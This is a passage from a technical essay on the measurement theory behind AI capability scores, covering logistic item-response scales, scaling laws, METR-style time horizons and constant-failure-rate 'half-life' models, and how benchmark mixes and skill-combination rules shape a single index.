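Steps that are equal on the old scale get larger on the new one, from 0.69 at the bottom to 2.05 at the top. Stretching the upper end makes the hard questions' curves less steep, which removes the link between slope and difficulty. The new scale fits the data exactly as well as the old one because Lord redrew the curves to match the new scale. He saw "no firm basis" for preferring the old scale.

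The old scale gives all the curves the same logistic shape, apart from their guessing floors, but harder questions have steeper curves. Switching to the new scale removes the link between steepness and difficulty, but the curves no longer share a shape. Requiring a shared shape selects the old scale, so anyone who calls the old scale's intervals a finding has to explain why the curves should share a shape.

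Ballou thinks it is a mistake to conclude from such rescalings that ability can only be ranked. The rescalings preserve every prediction, but additive conjoint measurement defines two improvements in ability as equal when they offset the same switch from one question to another, and a stretched scale no longer shows them as equal. Ballou points out that this argument doesn't require equal slopes. A theorem from 1971 covers cases in which ability and easiness are added and a third factor multiplies the sum, as the slope does in the ECI's equation. If the data meet the theorem's conditions, the abilities are again on an interval scale. Ballou thinks real test data are highly unlikely to meet such conditions exactly.

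He also shows that two different interval scales can both be correct. In his example, a firm rotates its workers among its machines and records each pair's output. A measurement theorist finds additive structure in the figures and uses it to rate the workers. An engineer then times them with a stopwatch and finds that output is the share of time the worker pays attention multiplied by the share of time the machine runs. The theorist's ratings are the logarithms of the engineer's.

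Suppose three workers pay attention 25%, 50% and 100% of the time. On every machine, each of the last two produces twice as much as the one before, so the theorist's ratings are equally spaced. On the engineer's scale, the second gap is twice the first. The firm has to decide which property it cares about.

Item response scales can also give results that few teachers would accept. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability on a very hard question as on a very easy one, if their slopes are equal. Ballou cites an American school test whose publisher adopted item response theory in 1981. Average reading scores rose by 91 points between grades 1 and 2 but by only 5 between grades 11 and 12. In mathematics, the standard deviation fell from 158 in grade 1 to 20 in grade 12, as if pupils had become far more alike. These results suggest that the scale measures something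 other than what most people mean by achievement, though they don't prove that it is wrong.

### Whether simple laws can justify the scale

A defender of the logistic scale can reply that physicists also chose their temperature scale partly because it made the laws of gases and heat simple. If capability has a linear relationship with other quantities on the logistic scale but not on rival scales, the logistic scale's intervals would be more than a convention. The two main candidates for such a law relate capability to training compute and to time horizons.

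For compute, Ho and colleagues assumed the straight line C = k ln F + b, where C is capability and F is training compute. They estimated k at 0.18 for the first LLaMA family, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. When they included distilled models, which learn partly from another model's outputs, they could add the Qwen 2.5 family, with a k of 0.15. Even if every family follows a straight line, multiplying compute by the same factor adds about 1.7 times as much capability in LLaMA 2 as in LLaMA 3.1, so there is not yet a single law across families. Ho and colleagues also concede that the relationship may not be linear.

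Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) used much more data in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, with 6,612 checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They used the probability that a model gave to the correct choice, rather than only whether its answer was right. Ability again rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. They fitted individual questions, so averaging across benchmarks can't have produced the straight line. But every version of their statistical model used a logistic curve.

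This matters because the straight line can follow from the choice of curve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Owen (2024) compared ways of predicting benchmark scores from compute and found a logistic curve the most accurate:

score = σ(β ln F + a)

The ECI's equation gives the same score as σ(α(C − D)). Setting the two equal gives

C = (β/α) ln F + D + a/α

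Capability is therefore linear in the logarithm of compute. Any other curve would give the same result if it were used in both equations, so the straight line is mostly a restatement of the S-shape that Ho and colleagues cited when they chose the logistic curve. The algebra doesn't guarantee that different benchmarks will give the same line for a family of models, so agreement between benchmarks would be real evidence.

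A more serious difficulty is that capability can also be linear in the logarithm of compute without a logistic curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that best capture the differences between models. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

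This component is a sum of raw percentages, so it treats each benchmark's response curve as a straight line. Ruan and colleagues used a logistic curve only afterwards, to predict performance on more complex tasks from the components. Two different curves have produced the same simple law, so we can't use the law to decide which curve is right. This is less surprising when scores stay away from the extremes, because a logistic curve is within half a percentage point of a straight line between 30% and 70%.

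Later work also casts doubt on a single law. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the data were described better by separate patterns for different skills than by one aggregate law, and that these patterns varied between benchmarks and model families.

The evidence from time horizons has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest, which gave an R² of 0.85. Using the log-odds of a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, instead of capability gave 0.75. The median over the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Combining benchmarks clearly helps to predict time horizons.

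But both methods rely on a logistic curve, so their agreement is evidence that log-odds on one set of tests correlate with log-odds on another. METR measures the length of its tasks by timing people, which makes the comparison partly independent, but the comparison doesn't include an alternative curve.

An R² of 0.85 is also too low to determine the spacing between capability scores. Suppose models are spread evenly between capabilities of 1.40 and 2.65, the values for Claude 2.0 and GPT-5. Squaring every capability would make a small gap at the top of this range 1.9 times as large as an originally equal gap at the bottom, but a linear fit between the squared and original values would still have an R² of about 0.99.

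### An experiment with freely estimated curves

To test the curve's shape, researchers would need results from many models on overlapping benchmarks. They could fit these results with the logistic curve, with one shared curve of any rising shape, and with a separate rising curve for each benchmark, then compare how well each fit predicts held-out scores. If the separate curves predict clearly best, the single-ability model supports only an ordering. If the shared curve predicts just as well, the data support a particular spacing, and the logistic curve's intervals are a finding to the extent that the shared curve resembles the logistic curve.

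The benchmarks would need to differ in slope as well as difficulty to rule out scales such as the exponential one. The scores would also have to be precise. At a 50% success rate, 2,500 independent answers give a standard error of one percentage point, which is enough to detect the six-point difference between the logistic curve and a straight line. To detect the one-point difference between the logistic and cumulative normal curves, researchers might want a standard error of a third of a point, which takes 22,500 answers. They could reach these numbers by running each question many times, and Truong and colleagues' collection of checkpoints shows that they could also obtain a large range of models.

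Perline and colleagues searched for the best increasing function in their data on convicts and military recruits, and the resulting abilities correlated highly with those from the Rasch model. This is some support for the logistic curve, but two scales can correlate highly even when equal gaps on one are unequal on the other. The squared capabilities in the example above correlate with the originals at 0.997. A new experiment should therefore compare the gaps directly.

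In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) come close to this design for language models, with data covering 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. They assume that a few underlying skills determine the scores. Their method can either use a fixed logistic curve or learn a separate rising curve for each benchmark with a small neural network.

However, Maia Polo and colleagues also assume that each skill depends linearly on the logarithm of model size, the logarithm of the amount of training data and the product of those two logarithms. This assumed link to size and data gives the skills a definite spacing even when every benchmark has its own curve. To test the response curve, a fit would have to estimate capabilities without using size, data or compute, and compare the estimates with them only afterwards.

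## Whether chaining steps into longer tasks gives an additive unit

Researchers choose response curves for their simplicity or fit, and several curves fit about equally well. Length and weight don't have this problem, because their equal steps come from physically combining objects, such as laying identical rods end to end. If capability had a similar operation, that operation could supply a unit and a reason to prefer one response curve.

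### Why lengths add

One can measure a rod without a ruler by laying copies of a short rod end to end until they match its length. If seven copies match, the rod is seven units long. One can then check that this rod and a five-unit rod, laid end to end, match twelve copies. Measurement theorists call this joining "concatenation". In 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell distinguished "fundamental" measurement, such as that of length, from "derived" measurement, which calculates one quantity from others, such as density from mass and volume. Perrier applies the distinction to AI and classes success rates on tasks as derived.

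The mathematician Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that lengths add if joining rods end to end meets a few conditions. Any two rods can be compared, and joining the same rod to each doesn't change which is longer. The total length doesn't depend on how the rods are grouped, and a joined pair is longer than either rod alone. Finally, enough copies of the shortest rod joined together are longer than any other rod, which is the Archimedean condition. Any objects that meet these conditions can be given numbers that add when the objects are joined. Only the unit is left to choose, so the result is a ratio scale.

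### Joining models and joining tasks

Unlike the length of two rods laid end to end, the success rate of two copies of a model working side by side depends on how someone combines their answers. If a model solves a task half the time, two independent attempts succeed 75% of the time when a perfect checker picks the correct answer, but only 50% when someone picks at random. With random picking, adding a weak model to a strong one lowers the success rate.

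Extra attempts also help little when they all fail for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, either every run succeeded or every run failed. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates from METR's curves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that combining the outputs of parallel runs didn't reproduce the gains from using a larger model.

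Tasks are better candidates because we can join them. We can ask a model to do one task and then another, and count a success only if it gets both right. The joined task should be at least as hard as either part, and we can keep adding tasks.

### Failure rates that add

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happens on the others. The chance of completing the task is

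P = pⁿ

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

−ln P = n × (−ln p)

The failure rate of a step is −ln p, where p is the chance that the step succeeds. This rate is close to the chance of failure when that chance is small. For example, a step that succeeds 99% of the time has a failure rate of 0.01005. Failure rates add even if the steps differ. A step that never fails has a rate of zero, so the scale has a true zero and only the unit is arbitrary.

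The table compares two models that succeed on 99% and 98% of single steps.

| Steps | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in log-odds | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.8% | 2.16 | 2.0 |

The gap between the two models in log-odds is larger on long tasks, although each model's reliability per step does not change with task length. A logistic model would therefore need steeper slopes for long tasks, which could matter for a suite like METR's that includes both long and short tasks. The ratio of the two models' per-step failure rates is the same at every length.

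This rule also implies a particular response curve. If λ is a model's failure rate per step, its chance of completing n steps is exp(−λn). Setting C = −ln λ and D = ln n gives

P = exp(−e^(−(C − D)))

This is the lopsided curve that approaches 100% slowly, and it spaces models differently from the logistic curve. If models really failed at a constant rate, that would be a reason to prefer this curve, apart from how well it fits.

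### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that AI agents do fail at a roughly constant rate. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the steps are minutes of human working time, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each one. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether it is treated as one task or as a chain of six ten-minute tasks.

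The model also predicts the horizons at other success rates. Setting P to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322h

By the same method, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of h and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's own estimate of the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference to be within the noise.

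| Curve or estimate | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 |
| Logistic curve with a slope of 1 | 0.25 |
| METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 0.10 |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Under the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR estimates about 70 minutes. This suggests that success falls more gradually with task length than the model predicts, though it isn't an independent test because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted logistic curve.

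*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative to the constant failure rate that explains the data about as well. It treats a task's duration as the strength of an opponent, where strength is the exponential of an Elo rating. In the simplest version, the odds of success are h/t, which is METR's curve with a slope of 1. Doubling the length of a task then halves the odds of success, whereas under a constant failure rate it squares the probability. For an agent that completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time, the two rules predict similar success on two-hour tasks, 67% if the odds halve and 64% if the failure rate is constant. On eight-hour tasks, they predict 33% and 17%. Only the constant failure rate makes a long task equivalent to a chain of independent short ones.

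In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k, to the half-life model:

P = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The constant s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as a task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The logistic curve fitted slightly better still, but its 99% horizons were 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right, so horizons at high success rates are very uncertain.

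### Why the success curve can't settle the matter

A success curve combines results from different tasks, so the failure rate can seem to fall even if it is constant on every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. About 28% of all attempts fail in the first ten minutes, but only 7% of those that survive to 100 minutes fail in the next ten, because nearly all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

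Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less. Such curves have an 80% horizon no longer than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in most of METR's estimates. With a suitable mixture of tasks, even failure rates that rise during every task could produce the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether its failure rate changes during the task. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. This equality holds for any mixture of rates, provided the mixture is the same at every length. Zhao used it to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. The results pointed to rising rates for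 nine of ten leading models on the newer task suite, but for three of five when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, and for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

Even this method assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR gives each task only one length and records only whether the agent finished, so its data generally can't show whether the assumption fails. To test it, researchers have to make the same task longer and check whether the early steps are still as hard.

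### What happens when researchers join steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on tasks of different lengths. The rule P = pⁿ fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. The rule is a reasonable first approximation, but a gradually changing failure rate might also fit better than a straight line or a threshold.

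To study single steps, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns.

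Part of the decline came from earlier errors making later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even when they scored only whether it had updated the previous total correctly. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the conversation also reduced accuracy. Earlier errors affected larger models too, but had little effect on models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

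Reasoning can introduce another kind of dependence. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, joined unrelated tasks, which is the closest experiment so far to laying rods end to end. For each model, they selected questions it had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several of them in one prompt. They remeasured accuracy on single questions in new runs, so lucky successes during selection couldn't explain a later drop.

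Most models did worse on the joined questions. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points per question when ten were joined. If a loss of that size lowered accuracy per question from 99% to 92%, the chance of getting all ten right would fall from 90% to 43%, assuming the errors are independent. But Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points per question in a test that used all the GPQA-Diamond questions in groups of six.

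The likely cause is that each question gets less reasoning when several are joined. In the open-weight models, reasoning per question shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions, with a typical exponent of −0.54. With ten questions, each received about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning. When Li and colleagues cut reasoning short by a similar amount on single questions, the models failed the same kinds of questions, and accuracy dropped even more. Joining questions raised most models' accuracy on two sets of questions that need little reasoning.

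Joining steps can therefore make the parts harder or easier. A problem's failure rate also depended on its position in the chain. When given 20 mathematics problems in one prompt, most models reasoned less about the later problems and lost more accuracy on them.

Zhao found a similar effect when the steps depended on each other. In each step, Qwen3-8B had to multiply the previous result by one number from a list and add another. Zhao ran each of 100 such chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. The first 24 steps were identical, but the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version and 573 of 800 on the long one. Most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens.

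In the 48-step runs, failures also became more frequent in the second half. If the failure rate were constant, the chance of reaching the end would equal the square of the chance of reaching the middle. Across several experiments with this model, it was about 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that. But when Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task, so the later steps were no harder in themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also did worse on the same early steps when they were part of a longer task. Both experiments used artificial arithmetic, which is very different from most agents' work.

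Error recovery can have the opposite effect. METR's researchers read transcripts of agents' runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. If a model repairs a constant share of its errors at every step, additivity still holds, with a lower failure rate, but it doesn't hold if the repair comes at the end. Suppose a model succeeds on 98% of steps, and a final round of testing lets it repair nine in ten failed attempts. It then completes 93.6% of 50-step tasks and 91.3% of 100-step tasks. If additivity held, the second figure would be the square of the first, or 87.7%.

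Failures can also share a cause. Suppose two programming tasks both require a tool that a model can use in only half of its runs, and nothing else goes wrong. The model then completes each task in 50% of runs. It also completes both in 50% of runs, not the 25% expected if the failures were independent.

### From tasks to models

So far, additivity holds only approximately, and only for some tasks. Starting each step in a new conversation and checking every intermediate result would enforce it more strictly. But the success rate on the whole chain would then follow from the success rates on single steps, so the long task would do little more than measure small failure rates. It would also leave out the dependence between steps, which is a large part of why long projects are hard.

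Even perfect additivity would give each model its own measure of task length. Suppose one model has a failure rate of 0.01 on an arithmetic step and 0.10 on a coding step, while another has rates of 0.02 and 0.05. The coding step is as long as ten arithmetic steps for the first model but only two and a half for the second. For all models to share a unit of task length, their failure rates would have to be in the same proportion on every kind of step. Researchers could test this, but it is unlikely to hold across all tasks because models have different strengths on different benchmarks. A task that a model can never do violates the Archimedean condition, because its failure rate is infinite and no number of easier steps can match it.

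Within a narrow family of tasks where the proportions hold, we can say that one model fails half as often per step as another. This is a ratio-scale statement about reliability, but it doesn't determine which differences in capability are equal, as a comparison of three successive models shows.

| Success per step | Failure rate | Half-life in steps | Logarithm of half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.041 | 17 | 2.83 |
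| 98% | 0.020 | 34 | 3.54 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 69 | 4.23 |

The improvement from 96% to 98% is twice as large as the improvement from 98% to 99% when measured by the reduction in failure rate, half as large when measured by the increase in half-life, and nearly the same size in logarithms. Sinha and colleagues prefer to measure the length of task a model can complete, and they use the same arithmetic to argue that short benchmarks can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. Their argument is good if a model's value lies in the length of the tasks it completes. But chaining tasks adds up the failure rates of one model, and no experiment of this kind chains the two improvements together.

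## Whether several skills can be added into one score

Long tasks usually need several skills. To repair a program, for example, an agent has to understand the request, find the fault and write the fix. A capability score combines all of a model's skills into one number. Whether that works depends on how the model's strengths and weaknesses interact on tasks that need several skills.

### Two rules for combining skills

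Under the compensatory rule, skills add up, so strength in one offsets weakness in another:

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − D)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels in two skills, D is the difficulty of the task and P is the chance of success. More general versions give each skill its own weight. Under the conjunctive rule, every skill must suffice. Each skill then has its own difficulty, and the chances multiply:

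P = σ(θ₁ − D₁) × σ(θ₂ − D₂)

The table compares two models on a task where all the difficulties are 0.

| Skill levels | Compensatory rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 25% |

The uneven model's skills add up to 0, so it scores the same as the balanced one under the compensatory rule. Under the conjunctive rule, its strong skill suffices 88% of the time and its weak skill 12% of the time, which multiply to a 10.5% chance of success. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains that success is likely under the compensatory rule if either skill is high, but under the conjunctive rule only if both are. ADeLe's prediction that a model will fail because one demand exceeds its ability follows the conjunctive pattern.

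The compensatory rule allows a single score if every benchmark weights the skills in the same proportions. The weighted sum of a model's skills is then one number, and the ECI's equation holds even though performance depends on several skills.

Under the conjunctive rule, one score can't summarize both skills. A model with both skills at −0.74 would also score 10.5% on the task above, tying with the uneven model. If both parts of the task become two units easier, the balanced model scores 61% and the uneven one 49%. A single score that rated the two models equal on the first task would wrongly predict a tie on the easier one.

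Results on one task can't reveal which rule is right. As with chained steps, logarithms give the conjunctive rule an additive form too, with each skill measured on a different scale:

ln P = ln σ(θ₁ − D₁) + ln σ(θ₂ − D₂)

Telling the rules apart takes several tasks that make different demands on the same skills.

### A comparison on planning problems

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares both rules on language-model data. It uses ACPBench-Hard, which has eight kinds of planning question with 130 questions each. Some are about which actions are possible in the current situation, and others are about which situations a planner could ever reach. The researchers tested 11 models from three families with and without step-by-step reasoning, and also in a program that let the models keep notes in files.

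| Statistical model | Prediction error on held-out answers | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One skill | 0.357 | 21,245 |
| Two skills, compensatory | 0.353 | 23,033 |
| Two skills, conjunctive | 0.325 | 20,978 |

Lower numbers are better in both columns. The error is the average negative log-likelihood, so using two conjunctive skills instead of one raised the typical probability given to the actual result from 70% to 72%. Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one planning skill can't fully make up for weakness in the other.

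Their comparison doesn't quite establish this. Their compensatory version gives both skills the same weight on every question, as in the equation above. Each language model's θ₁ + θ₂ is then a single number, so this version makes the same predictions as the one-skill model but has twice as many parameters. A fairer comparison would use a compensatory version that lets some questions depend more on one skill and others more on the other. The results are evidence against a single planning ability, but they don't show which rule combines the two skills.

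The two skills also responded differently to larger models and longer reasoning. Both changes made models better at working out what an action does, but their ability to judge what is reachable hardly changed. A single planning score would rise without showing that only one of the skills had improved much.

Psychometricians often use the compensatory rule even where the conjunctive one seems more plausible, because conjunctive models are harder to estimate. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) describes an experiment by DeMars, who generated artificial answers with the conjunctive rule and fitted both kinds of model to them. The estimation errors were almost the same for both, so a compensatory model can seem satisfactory even when its rule is wrong.

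### How many dimensions benchmark scores have

Most studies look for a few weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. They usually find that one of these sums accounts for a large share. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

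In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. The largest component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. The second component, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to benchmarks of agentic work, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. GPT-5 scored lowest on it, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

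These methods assume additivity because they build every dimension as a weighted sum. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores before the analysis, estimating each one from the five most similar cases. This may have made the data look more regular than they are.

The names of the dimensions are partly a matter of choice too. Suppose a benchmark depends on mathematical skill m and agentic skill c with weights u and v. The same sum can take another form:

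um + vc = ((u + v)/2)(m + c) + ((u − v)/2)(m − c)

The right-hand side describes each model by a general level, m + c, and a leaning towards mathematics, m − c. Both sides predict the same scores. "General capability" and "Claudiness" could therefore be combinations of two ordinary skills, and equal steps along the general axis needn't be equal steps in either skill.

Even the order of models along such dimensions can be very uncertain. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three dimensions to question-level results from six benchmarks. On each dimension, the range of plausible ranks for each of the top five models includes first place, and many ranges cover dozens or hundreds of places.

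*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis, argues that the single large dimension is mostly a stand-in for model size. A standard factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus error, was applied to results from 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Hard. It found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", which makes the factors depend on model size and converts the scores to log-odds after allowing for guessing. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

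Nearly all of this apparent breakup of the general factor came from converting the scores rather than from taking account of size. The thesis also reports a fit with the converted scores and no information about size, and there the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The choice of response curve, which is largely a convention, can therefore affect whether these benchmarks seem to have one large dimension or two. The structured model had better AIC and BIC values than the same model without size. It also predicted tasks left out of the fit somewhat better than principal components did, though the difference was well within what chance could produce. None of these fits tested whether the factors add.

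### Indices with several skills

The strongest reason to use more than one skill is that no single ranking of tasks by difficulty fits both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

In 2026 the researchers who had added human groups to Ho and colleagues' data built a Bayesian index with four skills: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests. The best models scored above every human group in science. In fluid intelligence they were probably above the average person but below the experts. The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-skill version.

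The researchers estimated the four skills from only the 6% of possible scores that were available, about six for each model or human group. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of skills. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill, and assumed that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently on the agentic scale.

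The index uses the compensatory rule. The researchers also tried a conjunctive version, but the fit did not converge. A compromise between the two rules converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. Because the researchers had just six scores to estimate four skills, the failure to converge is only weak evidence against the conjunctive rule.

Luo and colleagues came closer to testing additivity in their study of BIG-Bench Hard. They placed models and questions on a two-dimensional map and extended the Rasch model with the distance between them:

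ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β − d

θ is the model's overall level, β is the easiness of the question and d is the distance between the two on the map. If distances made no difference, the additive part θ + β would be enough. The distances let one model do better on some questions and another on others, as if they had different skills.

In a test on 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid 57,400 answers at a time and predicted them with and without the distances. Both versions allowed each model its own level for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the distances reduced the prediction error from 0.354 to 0.332, and the error fell in all ten rounds. This is good evidence that a simple sum of capability and easiness misses something. But the improvement may overstate the role of separate skills, because the additive part gives all questions the same slope and the distances could partly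 make up for that.

Two models can have nearly the same total score but get different questions right. A small Phi-3 model and a much larger DeepSeek model gave 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers out of 5,761, but on 2,158 questions only one of them was right. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from a tendency to do better on questions with particular correct answers, such as "Yes" or "B". Without that contribution, the Phi-3 model ranked 814th of 1,348 and the DeepSeek model 97th. Whoever builds the score has to decide whether to count such a tendency as part of capability.

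### Why averages depend on units

Even if the skills are scored separately, people will want an overall score, and the obvious way to get one is to average the separate scores. Suppose model A solves 60 mathematics problems and has a time horizon of 2 hours, while model B solves 50 problems and has a time horizon of 5 hours.

| Unit for time horizon | Model A's average | Model B's average |
|---|---|---|
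| Hours | (60 + 2)/2 = 31 | (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 |
| Minutes | (60 + 120)/2 = 90 | (50 + 300)/2 = 175 |

Changing the unit from hours to minutes gives model B the higher average instead of model A, although the models have not changed. The statement "A has the higher average" is therefore meaningless under the rule for meaningful statements that Marichal shares with Suppes and Zinnes.

Units cause the same problem when they are less visible. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering both set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If model A scores 170 in mathematics and 160 in software, and model B scores 160 and 168, their averages are 165 and 164, so A leads. The choice of 150 is arbitrary. If the software index had set GPT-5 at 170 instead, the software scores would be 190 and 206, the averages would be 180 and 183, and B would lead.

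Multiplying solves the problem for scales with a true zero. Model A's product is 120 in hours and model B's is 250, and switching to minutes multiplies both by 60, so their order stays the same. Marichal cites a theorem that the rule must be a product, possibly with each quantity raised to a power, if the combined score must also be on a ratio scale and the units are independent. But products fail for scales like the ECI, where the zero is arbitrary. Scores of 1 and 5 have a smaller product than scores of 3 and 2, but adding 10 to the first score in each pair makes the products 55 and 26, which reverses the order.

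Decision theorists try to convert all the scales to a common unit before adding them. Labreuche and Grabisch (2018), in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales in multicriteria*, give the example of a car buyer who can't easily say whether fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 km is better than a top speed of 200 km/h. They ask the buyer to name a completely unacceptable level and a perfectly satisfactory one for each feature, and set these to 0 and 1 on every scale, so that no feature can then be rescaled independently of the others.

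An average person and a domain expert could serve as the two levels for language models. But someone would still have to decide that going from average to expert is worth as much in mathematics as in programming, and benchmark results can't settle that value judgement.

### How the benchmark mix sets the axis

The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark instead of averaging units in this way. The slope converts log-odds on that benchmark into a shared unit of capability. This conversion makes sense if all the benchmarks measure the same thing. If they measure different skills, the fitted axis is a compromise that depends on how many benchmarks test each skill.

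In a simple case, the log-odds on every mathematics benchmark are m minus a difficulty, and on every coding benchmark c minus a difficulty. If all the slopes are 1 and every model has taken every benchmark, the single capability that best fits the log-odds by least squares is, apart from the choice of zero,

C = (number of mathematics benchmarks × m + number of coding benchmarks × c) / total number of benchmarks

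Ho and colleagues expect that splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence. Because the mix of benchmarks now acts as a set of weights, that doubling can change more than the scale's unit, as an example with three invented models released a year apart shows.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Score with one benchmark each | Score after splitting the mathematics benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
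| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Third | 2.5 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.67 |

With one benchmark per skill, progress speeds up, with yearly gains of 1.25 and then 1.50, but after the split it slows down, with gains of 1.50 and then 1.17. The models' answers are unchanged, and their ranking is the same in both columns.

The effect in real data is smaller but still matters. When Ho and colleagues dropped random benchmarks, they got a range of 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, with the upper end about one and a half times the lower. The subsets all came from the same pool of benchmarks, which they think probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Random subsets keep roughly the same lean, so the range doesn't include the effect of starting from a different pool.

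Ho and colleagues suggest that users could give more weight to the benchmarks they find most relevant or reliable. This would at least make the choice of weights explicit, but a software company and a drug company would then have different scales.

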